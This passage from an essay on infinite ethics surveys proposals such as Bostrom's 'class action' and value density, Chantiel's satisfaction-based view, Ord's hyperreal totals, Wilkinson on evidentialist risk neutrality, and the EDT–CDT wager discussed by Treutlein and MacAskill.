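Before Chantiel, Bostrom considered a very similar proposal that he calls "class action". If there are infinitely many exact copies of you, you can think of yourself as all of them at once, a larger agent he writes as "YOU". When you save a drowning child, YOU save infinitely many children. He notes that EDT supports thinking this way and suggests that causal decision theorists could still adopt class action as a moral rule.

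Even with class action, the total value of the universe is still undefined, so Bostrom combines class action with a measure of value per unit of space and time. He divides the net value inside a sphere by the sphere's size and lets the sphere grow. If the result approaches the same number wherever the sphere is centered, that number is the universe's value density. One rescue doesn't change the density, but it does change if every copy of the rescuer does the same and the copies are spread fairly evenly.

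This measure gives a definite answer without weighing descriptions, but it depends on where people are. Moving unhappy people ever further apart could raise the density without making any of them happier. Chantiel presents avoiding this problem as an advantage of the newcomer's point of view. An unhappy person whose neighbour is thinking of scattering unhappy people would be just as unhappy after the move, so scattering doesn't improve that situation. Chantiel admits that some other rearrangement might raise V, but not without limit.

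Bostrom thinks class action could also reduce what he calls fanaticism. If infinite value always outweighs finite value, an agent might sacrifice everyone on Earth for a minute chance of creating an infinite paradise. Under class action, saving one child is already linked to infinitely many rescues, and that link is much more reliable than any scheme for creating a paradise. But the advantage disappears if some infinite goods outrank others, because the agent could then pursue a tiny chance of the higher kind. He concludes that every remedy he has examined has serious drawbacks.

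Carlsmith reaches a similar verdict on totals, averages, infinite numbers and weighting by simplicity. He isn't very worried about paralysis, since counting the difference one makes would deal with acts that have finite effects. He thinks the hard problem is comparing infinite outcomes, which an evidential agent has to do all the time. In practice, he tentatively advises helping civilisation survive until it is wise enough to handle the problem better.

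### Newer work

Some recent proposals would help causal agents too. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests that someone who cares about average welfare, but can affect only finitely many people, should compare the people she affects with the average in the rest of the universe. If that average is 0.6, raising the welfare of ten existing people by 0.1 each counts as +1, and creating a person with welfare 0.5 counts as −0.1. She no longer needs to change the average, but the average must still exist, so the reordering problem remains.

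Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite numbers, each of which gets bigger when you add 1. Bostrom had tried a version of this, crediting Ord with part of the idea. If everyone in an infinite line has welfare 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which define a hyperreal number called ω. If the second person has welfare 3 instead, the totals are 1, 4, 5, 6 and so on, which define ω + 2. One person's gain therefore makes the universe better even if no one else makes the same choice. But in Bostrom's version, some comparisons depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice, and once we make that choice, rearranging people can change a universe's value.

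Ord also thinks it is premature to limit utility just to avoid infinities, as Chantiel does with satisfaction. A commenter on Chantiel's essay gives one reason to agree. If satisfaction can't fall below 0, another fifty years of torture for someone who has suffered for an unimaginably long time might matter less than a speck of dust in an ordinary person's eye. Chantiel eventually proposed allowing infinitesimal differences in satisfaction for people who would care about those fifty years. That answers the objection, but it relies on the kind of quantity that Chantiel had told Slider the system didn't need.

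Correlations across a very large universe may also affect how people should treat risk in moral choices. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that, on plausible assumptions about the world, EDT requires people to be risk-neutral in these choices. Suppose an agent can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three, and she prefers the certain rescue because she is cautious. If a million others will do as she does, and their gambles are independent, gambling will almost certainly save about 1.5 million people, while playing safe will save about a million. Her caution then gives her no reason to refuse the gamble. If infinitely many people will do as she does, both options save infinitely many people, so she again needs a way to compare the rates at which they save people.

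Treutlein models cooperation between finitely many distant agents, although he thinks an infinite universe is the most likely setting for it. He expects a solution to infinite ethics to leave his conclusions unchanged. He also mentions a wager, developed by MacAskill, Vallinder and others, for people who are unsure about EDT. Suppose someone is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and their donation would cause one life to be saved but is evidence that a million are saved. If lives count equally under both theories, EDT contributes 10,000 expected lives and CDT contributes 0.99. With infinitely many similar donors, any positive credence in EDT makes the expected number of lives saved infinite, but the expected number of lost holidays is infinite too. The wager involves no infinities on Chantiel's scale. If the universe is certainly infinite, the project worth 10⁻¹⁰ to an evidential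 agent and nothing to a causal one is worth 10⁻¹² to someone who is 1% confident in EDT.
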